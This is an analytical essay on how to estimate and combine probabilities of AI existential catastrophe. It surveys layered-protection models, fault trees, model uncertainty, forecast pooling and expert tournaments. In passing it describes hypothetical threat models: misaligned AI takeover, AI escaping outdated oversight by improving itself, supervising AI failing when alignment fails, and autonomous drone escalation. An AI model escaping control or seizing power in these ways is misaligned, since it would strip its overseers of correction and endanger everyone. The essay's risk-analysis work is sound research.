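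Elga's argument is a good reason not to switch from one end of a range to the other between decisions. It is a much weaker reason to invent an exact number, since an arbitrary 45% is no better supported than the range it came from. But using ranges does not make hard decisions easier. Bradley, who defends them in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, calls his conclusions about how to make decisions with them "largely negative".

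Ranges work best when every value in the range supports the same choice. If a law protecting whistleblowers is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, someone with a range of 1% to 20% can support it without a better estimate. For the model release, officials need a further principle. Acting on the midpoint, 10.5%, or preparing for the worst case would mean keeping the model closed. A strong presumption in favour of freedom could justify releasing it. Any of these principles could be reasonable, but the public can judge the decision only if officials state the range, the drawbacks of each option and the principle they used. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions on freedom is therefore also a reason to publish rough numbers.

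## How the probabilities of separate pathways combine

Suppose someone gives misaligned takeover a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, an AI-enabled power grab 3%, gradual disempowerment 2% and misuse 1%. These numbers alone do not settle the chance that at least one of the four happens. It is 11% if the pathways exclude one another. If they are independent, so that learning about one would reveal nothing about the rest, the total is

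1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.106,

or 10.6%. It is only 5% if the three smaller ones occur only in futures where takeover occurs too.

In general, the total cannot be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum (or 100%, if the sum is more than that). When the probabilities are small, independence gives almost the same answer as adding, because two unlikely and unrelated events rarely coincide. When they are ten times larger, the difference is substantial:

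| How the pathways relate | 5%, 3%, 2% and 1% | 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 11% | Impossible, since the sum is 110% |
| They are independent | 10.6% | 74.8% |
| The smaller ones occur only with the largest | 5% | 50% |

The total probability of catastrophe from four pathways is at least the largest of their probabilities and at most their sum. The largest is at least a quarter of the sum, so two people who agree on the four probabilities can disagree about the total by at most a factor of four. That is small compared with the disagreement about misaligned takeover alone, where Soares's estimate is millions of times higher than Thorstad's.

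### Common causes and double counting

Some conditions would make every pathway more likely. If AI improves very quickly, companies have less time to test it, governments less time to pass laws, and people less time to notice that they are losing influence. Companies in a race may neglect both alignment and protection against misuse. Weak courts and legislatures make a coup easier and a careless release more likely. Grey and Segerie discuss racing, indifference and failures of collective action separately from misuse and misalignment.

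Suppose there is a 10% chance of such dangerous conditions. If they arise, the four pathways have independent probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and otherwise none of them can happen. Averaged over both cases, the pathways still have probabilities of 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%. But the total is now

0.10 × 0.748 ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5% instead of 10.6%, because the catastrophes are bunched together in the same few futures. That would be little comfort to people who discovered that the dangerous conditions had arrived, since their risk would be 75%. Halving the chance of those conditions would cut the total to 3.7%. Eliminating takeover, the largest pathway, would only cut it to 5%.

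Adding the probabilities of separate pathways double counts any scenario that belongs to more than one of them. Suppose there is a 4% chance of an AI takeover with no human power grab, a 2% chance of a power grab with no takeover, and a 1% chance that a junta uses AI to seize power and then loses it to the AI. The chance of a takeover is then 5%, and the chance of a power grab is 3%. These add up to 8%, but the chance of at least one is 7%, because the sum counts the junta scenario twice.

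Writers label the pathways quite differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews many attempts to classify such risks and finds the categories "fairly subjective". One of the lists treats an AI race and rogue AI as separate categories, although a race could lead to a rogue AI takeover. Adding the probabilities of the two would count a takeover that resulted from a race twice.

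One remedy is to put each scenario in a single category. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They assign each scenario to the first category that fits from an ordered list: unintentional omnicide, then omnicide intended by a state, by another institution, by a few individuals, and by an AI system.

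In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. In the scenario for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments prepares a vaccine for its own staff, then releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. This second scenario could count as misuse or as a failed power grab, but the rule counts it once.

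The rule determines the total but not how it should be divided among the categories. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, rival states program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. The drones escalate, leaders struggle to stop them, and the fighting continues as humans die out. Critch and Tsimerman classify this scenario under states, although loss of control over AI is a large part of what goes wrong. An estimate of the risk from uncontrollable AI that counted only their AI category would therefore omit it. The taxonomy also leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass killing, so a total based on it would underestimate the probability of existential catastrophe.

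### Competing risks

Humanity can permanently lose its future only once. Preventing one catastrophe still leaves it exposed to the others, just as a patient cured of cancer may later die of heart disease. Statisticians call such threats competing risks.

When several pathways could lead to catastrophe, a statement such as "5% for takeover" is ambiguous. It could mean a 5% chance that takeover is the catastrophe that actually happens, or a 5% chance that takeover would happen if no other catastrophe came first. Probabilities of the first kind can be added once each scenario is assigned to a single pathway. Adding probabilities of the second kind can overstate the total, because the scenarios they cover can overlap.

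Suppose the original four probabilities are of the second sort and are independent. Eliminating takeover then lowers the total from 10.6% to 5.9%. The fall is 4.7 percentage points instead of five because, in a few of the futures that would have ended in takeover, another pathway now leads to catastrophe. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%, eliminating the largest pathway lowers the total from 74.8% to 49.6%, a fall of about 25 points instead of 50. In general, the fall equals the probability of the eliminated pathway multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others.

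Elga, who has co-written a paper on this effect, agrees that it is modest when people have a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk. Someone who gives each pathway a few percent can therefore mostly ignore the effect if the pathways are independent, but someone who thinks catastrophe is likely cannot.

Overlap can matter much more. Suppose a power grab occurs only in futures where takeover would also occur, and the two smallest pathways occur only where a power grab would. Eliminating takeover then lowers the total from 5% to 3%, because the power grab would still happen in most of those futures. Eliminating only the power grab leaves the total at 5%. People who agree that the total is 5% could therefore disagree widely about how much a particular safeguard would help.

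### Four layers of protection

One can also estimate the total directly by asking what would have to fail. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity (oversight).

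The three philosophers compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each layer, the probability of destruction is

The probability that none of T, C, A and O occurs is P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. Their examples show how widely the results can vary:

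| Chance that each layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

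The strong optimist thinks each layer has a 90% chance of working, and the pessimist thinks it has a 10% chance. With four layers, their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity, then keeping the risk below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail. This is a useful test of whether an optimist's estimates are consistent. But an optimist who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% and the chance of alignment or oversight at 90% gets a risk of 2%, and the arithmetic doesn't show that this is unreasonable. As with the multiple-stage fallacy, the result depends on whether each probability has been properly adjusted for the failures before it.

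The 6.25% estimate is also hard to compare with others. It covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's runs only to 2070. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but excludes outcomes where AI rules politically and lets people live much as they like.

It is also not a total for all four pathways. An AI that faithfully helped a dictator would not have the goal of destroying humanity, so neither alignment nor oversight, as the model defines them, would necessarily stop a power grab. In their later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that the model leaves out some disasters, such as a nuclear war that an AI race provokes before anyone builds extremely powerful systems.

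### Whether the layers fail together

The total risk is lower when catastrophes overlap, but higher when failures of protection do. If each of four layers of protection has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they are independent. It could be as high as 50% if they always fail together, or as low as zero if at least one always works.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the obstacles to each layer are independent. For example, a ban is hard because countries compete, while oversight is hard because no safety system is perfectly reliable. Grossi replies in *What are the odds?* (2025) that the layers may still depend on one another. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, which works only if the supervising AI is aligned, so if alignment fails, much of oversight fails too.

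Grossi considers someone who knows nothing about the layers and so gives each a 50% chance. If half of the possible methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, Grossi reasons, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The risk becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.094,

or 9.4%, half as high again as 6.25%. If a third of the methods rely on alignment and another third on a successful ban, the same reasoning gives 10.4%.

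The point about dependence is sound, but the numbers are not quite consistent. Grossi assumes that aligned AI always provides working oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, that kind of oversight must have at least a 50% chance, but Grossi gives it only 25%. The results also depend on how one happens to divide the methods. If one method in ten relied on aligned AI, the same procedure would give 6.9%.

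A simpler approach is to estimate how likely oversight is to work if alignment has failed. A probability of 10% makes the total 11.25%, and even zero makes it only 12.5%, because the first three layers still have to fail. Oversight's dependence on alignment can therefore at most double the moderate optimist's estimate. Larger increases would require the plateaus to be less reliable too.

An attempt to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a scenario in which an accident persuades governments to restrict AI and research funding disappears. Extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are out of date. In the formula, "the ban fails" covers both this case and one where nobody tried to ban AI, although oversight may be much less likely to work after a failed attempt.

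Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a similar problem. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, there is no ban, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They want governments to be ready to use any accident or near miss to restrict dangerous research, though they don't conclude that people should allow accidents. Their commentators Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that anger over lost jobs might lead to a ban instead. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such anger has usually delayed automation without stopping it, and that rapid automation could also make AI harder to remove from the economy.

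Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether success in one layer would be enough. Even if AI stopped improving, Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk would remain, because it comes from the widespread use of ordinary systems. Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. The authors reply that if AI can destroy humanity slowly, it is already powerful enough that no technical plateau has occurred. This keeps the formula valid but makes a technical plateau much less likely. Lowering its chance from 50% to 20%, with the other layers unchanged, would raise the risk from 6.25% to 10%.

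Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, thinks the risk is lower because the authors have not shown that powerful AI would enter a destructive conflict with humanity. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they rarely try to wipe one another out. The authors reply that countries deter one another partly because their strength is comparable, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AI. That is a fair reason not to rely on the comparison with countries, but it does not show that AI would want to destroy anyone.

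### Fault trees

Engineers have analysed combinations of failures this way for decades. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, as with the four layers of protection. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, as with the four pathways. An event tree starts with an initial failure and works forwards, branching according to whether each safety system works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the American nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

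A tree can make shared causes visible. Suppose ten different threats each have a 20% chance of arising, and each leads to catastrophe only if monitoring fails, which has a 25% chance. Every branch then has a 5% chance. Treating the branches as independent gives a total of about 40%. But if all ten rely on the same monitoring, it works or fails for all of them at once, and the total is

0.25 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.22,

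or 22%.

Barrett and Baum applied risk analysis to this subject in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). But Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think the classical methods suit AI poorly. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail, whereas AI systems do many kinds of work in unpredictable settings, and their errors can be hard to notice.

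Jackson and colleagues see more promise in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. A network can represent how a race to develop AI makes several pathways more likely, and new test results can update the probabilities of all of them. But it needs many more probabilities than a simple tree, and experts find these hard to judge, so even a network that represents dependence accurately may rest on guesses.

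### Outcomes with and without a prior catastrophe

A tree that starts from a sudden disaster can miss gradual disempowerment altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October, keep a separate place for it. They write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E for an existential outcome, which may be extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe occurs. The total is then

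P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an existential outcome if it does, and there is a 3% chance of an existential outcome without the catastrophe. The total probability of an existential outcome is then 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5%. The two parts can be added without double counting because they cover futures with and without the catastrophe, even if racing or weak institutions contribute to both.

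Q, humanity's chance of surviving a catastrophe if one occurs, can be misleading by itself. Suppose better safeguards halve the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would have survived. The chance of existential catastrophe falls from 2% to 1.5%, but Q also falls, from 80% to 70%, so anyone who looked only at Q would think the safeguards had made things worse.

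### Pathways nobody has listed

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) recommends estimating the total risk both from a list of ways to be destroyed and from a list of ways to survive. Missing an item makes the first estimate of the risk too low and the second too high, so Dung treats them as lower and upper bounds.

His example of a missing way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some misaligned and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. They agree that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They argue by analogy that someone who lists the usual reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will rarely find that the real reason was not on the list. The analogy is a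 little generous, because we know from experience why people miss parties and have no such experience with superintelligence.

Dung's bounds hold only if the probabilities behind them are right, but they can be checked against each other. Carlsmith's argument, with its first premise set to 100%, gives about 8% for misaligned takeover by 2070, which serves as a lower bound. The moderate optimist's four layers give an upper bound of 6.25% over thousands of years. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so nobody should accept both sets of numbers unless they rest on different definitions of catastrophe.

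Adding a category called "other" makes a list complete but gives little help in estimating what belongs there. If Grossi's ignorant forecaster gives an unknown fifth layer a 50% chance of working, the risk halves from 6.25% to 3.1%. If "other" contains four separate layers, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number or range for the overall risk without an assumption about the unknown. Similarly, Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every possible omnicide by definition, but an estimate for "unintentional" will reflect only the scenarios the forecaster has thought of.

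A forecaster can still check how much probability they have left for pathways not on their list by estimating the total separately and comparing it with the combined probability of the listed ones. If they give existential catastrophe from AI a 15% chance overall, and their four pathways come to 11% without overlap, they have left 4% for everything else. If their overall estimate is 9%, they have counted something twice, set a pathway too high or set the total too low.

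## What model uncertainty does to an estimate

Comparing a total estimate with the estimates for individual pathways catches some mistakes, but the same faulty reasoning can affect both. When an estimate is very low, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong can easily be larger than the estimate itself.

### When the argument might be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg imagine that scientists study a possible catastrophe and put its probability at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is its probability if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so

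P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The scientists' one in a billion is only P(X | A). Suppose their argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

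P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the scientists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion piece of bad luck.

Ord and his co-authors apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the scientists' figure should stand, the probability of catastrophe is still about one in ten million. They also answer the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to end the world, because there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the two risks cancel out.

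### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, builds a model from the asteroid's measured position and speed, and calculates its path. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and model (M) are adequate and the calculation (C) is correct:

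P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The last term has no condition because they assume that arithmetic errors are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. The usual division into model and parameter uncertainty leaves out these errors and can also miss a failure of the background theory.

All three kinds of failure have happened. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another processed it as metric.

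Evidence on how often such failures occur is patchy. Journals had retracted only about six in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one analysis put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, and audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Many of these errors are harmless, since a wrong decimal place rarely reverses a conclusion. But journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices, so an estimate of one in a thousand for the chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low.

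The paper's main test case is the particle collider, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same matter. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put this risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

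The original estimate of the collider's risk contained a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create dangerous black holes. Physicists offered three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. And if they could, similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Layered arguments like these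 are much less likely to all fail than any single one is.

Ord and colleagues still thought the case was incomplete. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the probability of disaster to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given an unsound case, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a number that low. It was reasonable to ask for a justification, but assuming a number that low is less bold than they suggest, because an argument for safety can be flawed even when the activity is safe, as their strangelet example shows.

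### Applying the correction to AI

The formula gives a weighted average, so the result always lies between the argument's estimate and P(X | not A), which can be called the fallback. A minute estimate will almost always go up, because nearly any fallback is higher. Carlsmith's original 5% could go either way. If someone trusts his argument at 60% and has a fallback of 1%,

P(X) = 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 1% = 3.4%.

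A fallback of 10% gives 7%, and with a fallback of 5%, doubting the argument makes no difference at all. Here is the same correction applied to the much lower and higher estimates from Thorstad and Soares, again trusting each argument at 60%:

| | Original estimate | With a 1% fallback | With a 10% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 3.4% | 7% |
| Soares | 77% | 46.6% | 50.2% |

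The correction shrinks the gap between Soares's and Thorstad's estimates from a factor of nearly four million to about 120 with the lower fallback and 13 with the higher one.

Model uncertainty therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself. Dismissing Carlsmith's 5% because his model might be wrong also requires a low fallback, and using the same doubt to raise Thorstad's estimate requires one that isn't tiny. Thorstad could reply that such a strange prediction deserves almost no probability without a good argument for it. If his fallback were one in a million, his total would still be only about one in two million. Choosing a fallback therefore raises the same disagreement over reference classes.

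The fallback also depends on how the argument fails. If AI systems turn out not to seek power, the chance of takeover is close to zero. If Carlsmith has overlooked an easy route to takeover, it may be well above 5%. Someone might divide their 40% doubt into a 30% chance of the first kind of failure, with a fallback of 0.5%, and a 10% chance of the second, with a fallback of 20%. The total is then

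0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 20% = 5.15%,

almost exactly where it started. Carlsmith had also tried to allow for doubts about his own reasoning when he chose his numbers, so correcting his 5% may count some of those doubts twice.

### Two ways to average

Disagreement between people raises a similar problem. In one forecasting study, a group worried about AI typically gave existential catastrophe a 20% chance, and a sceptical group gave it 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10%.

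The main alternative works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. This method, also called logarithmic pooling, is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

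*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one of two models is roughly right and nobody knows which, each should get half the weight, as in the formula for unsound arguments. Probabilities are also the right scale for decisions, because the expected number of deaths from a risk rises in proportion to its probability. The arithmetic mean also limits the damage from one unreliable source. If the sceptical group lowered its estimate to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about one in 63,000, and the worried group's reasons would count for almost nothing, however good they were.

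Averaging odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The arithmetic mean gives each a third. Forecasters can rescale the numbers, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. Pooling estimates for several AI pathways this way creates the same problem.

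An argument on the other side is that logarithmic pooling gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 20 million.

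Logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether people combine their views before or after updating on new evidence. The arithmetic mean does not. Suppose both groups in the forecasting study see evidence that doubles their odds of catastrophe. Their arithmetic mean is 18.3% if they combine first and 16.8% if they update first.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports that logarithmic pooling has performed very well on real-world forecasts, but says the choice of pooling method should depend on context. Forecasters can score pooling methods only on questions that have already been answered, and a method that works well on those may not suit rival theories about an unprecedented event.

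The best pooling rule depends on why people disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out the assumptions under which different rules are exactly right. For example, the geometric mean of odds is right if both people have exaggerated their log odds by a factor of two. That assumption seems to fit the AI dispute poorly, because both sides know much the same arguments and disagree about whether they are sound. The dispute looks more like a choice between rival models, which favours the arithmetic mean.

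But the arithmetic mean doesn't have to give both sides equal weight. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right would get

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%,

which is close to the geometric result.

### Sampling possible worlds

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay by a health economist using the name Froolow, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, almost ten times lower than most experts' estimates. The choice of average explains this low figure. Froolow had asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, to estimate a set of steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, and their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

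The lower figure came from Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For each of 5,000 simulated worlds, a computer picked one person's answer to each question and multiplied the answers together. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them had a risk of 50% or more.

Most of the worlds look fairly safe because the steps' probabilities are multiplied, so one low probability keeps the total low even if the others are high. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that total unchanged. A simpler example has two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible worlds then have risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance.

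Critics replied that decisions depend on this average, not on the typical world. An insurer that covered thousands of such risks and charged as if each were 9% would soon go bankrupt. Relying on the typical world can also overstate the risk. If two uncertain steps were necessary for survival instead of for catastrophe, three of the four worlds would have a risk above 90%, though the average would be 75%.

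Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why people have found no sign of aliens. The typical world does matter for that question. If a coin toss decided between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but it would be unsurprising to find no aliens. For AI catastrophe, the average is the overall risk, so an even chance of a 3% or a 33% risk amounts to an 18% risk.

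The survey data confirm that the averaging, and not the sampling, produced the low figure:

| | Average each step, then multiply | Average the sampled worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |

Sampling makes no difference to the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is high in the first column because answers near 100% pull it up strongly, and low in the second because worlds near zero pull it down. Someone who prefers that method could use the same survey to defend either 18.7% or 1.6%.

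Froolow accepted that there was a case for the arithmetic mean but cared more about the spread of results than about the 1.6%. In one of Froolow's analogies, a new homeowner learns that one electrician's houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year and all others have a 1% chance. The obvious first step is to find out who wired their house. Similarly, learning whether alignment is easy before taking drastic precautions could be very valuable.

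This is a good argument for research, but it works only if the spread reflects something people can discover. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on future luck and the other because they think alignment is either very easy or very hard. Research could firm up only the second answer, but the sampling treats both the same way. The survey suggests that one useful question is whether a dangerous AI would go on to disempower humanity. The 14 self-described experts put the chance at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between their overall estimates.

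Another weakness of the sampling, which Froolow acknowledged, is that it treats the steps as unrelated, although an AI that is hard to align may also be hard to contain. In the two-step example, if the steps are always both 10% or both 90%, the average rises from 25% to 41%. The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow, at a reader's suggestion, removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of answers to each question.

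### Carlsmith's model with an outside view

A later team built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in the modelling program Analytica and added a way to account for general doubts about it. Users enter their own probability for each of his six premises or choose his reviewers' probabilities, then make a separate estimate from the outside view, judging the case by comparing it with similar ones instead of by its details.

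Users of the model consider five comparisons. Some support worry, such as the tendency of more capable species to displace others. Others support doubt, including the poor record of predictions about doom, the distant future and revolutionary technologies. Users must also judge how likely this century is to be the most important in history. The team warns that predictions of disaster could be too high because people underestimate how hard others will work to prevent one.

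Users also decide how much weight to give each view. If Carlsmith's 5% gets three times the weight of an outside-view estimate of 1%, the weighted average is 4%. If the outside-view estimate is 20%, the average is 8.75%. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which would change these results to 3% and 12.5%. The outside-view estimate has the same role here as the fallback in the formula for unsound arguments, and the model includes no independent way to choose its value.

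The team also used the model to examine Froolow's result. They started with Carlsmith's numbers and gradually increased the uncertainty about each premise. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed.

However, moving the sliders cannot fix the argument's structure. The model still requires all six of Carlsmith's steps and treats the uncertainties about them as independent. Workshop participants noted that an AI might take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's fourth premise excludes that scenario, so a user who takes it seriously has to account for it by raising the outside-view estimate.

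## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Correcting an argument for its possible flaws requires an estimate that doesn't depend on the argument, and an obvious source is the judgement of many informed people. Several groups have collected such judgements since 2022, but some asked about extinction, some asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and others combined extinction with permanent disempowerment.

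### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on subjects related to existential risk and 89 superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers awarded cash prizes for good written reasoning.

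Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
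| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. They put the chances for nuclear war at 4% and 0.074%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%.

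Neither AI question covers permanent disempowerment, so the 0.38% is not an estimate of the probability of misaligned takeover. Some of the main arguments for low numbers, like RAND's, were that millions of people live in remote places and that killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. But people who expect the danger to arrive with much more capable AI would show the same pattern. The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants recalled arguing through slow written comments spread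 over dozens of questions, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk. People who already worried about extinction may also have been more willing to spend months discussing it. This selection probably raised the experts' median, though nobody can tell by how much.

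Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The fifth who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though only five experts were in this group. Superforecasters predicted answers better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Their advantage may only mean that they know one another's habits.

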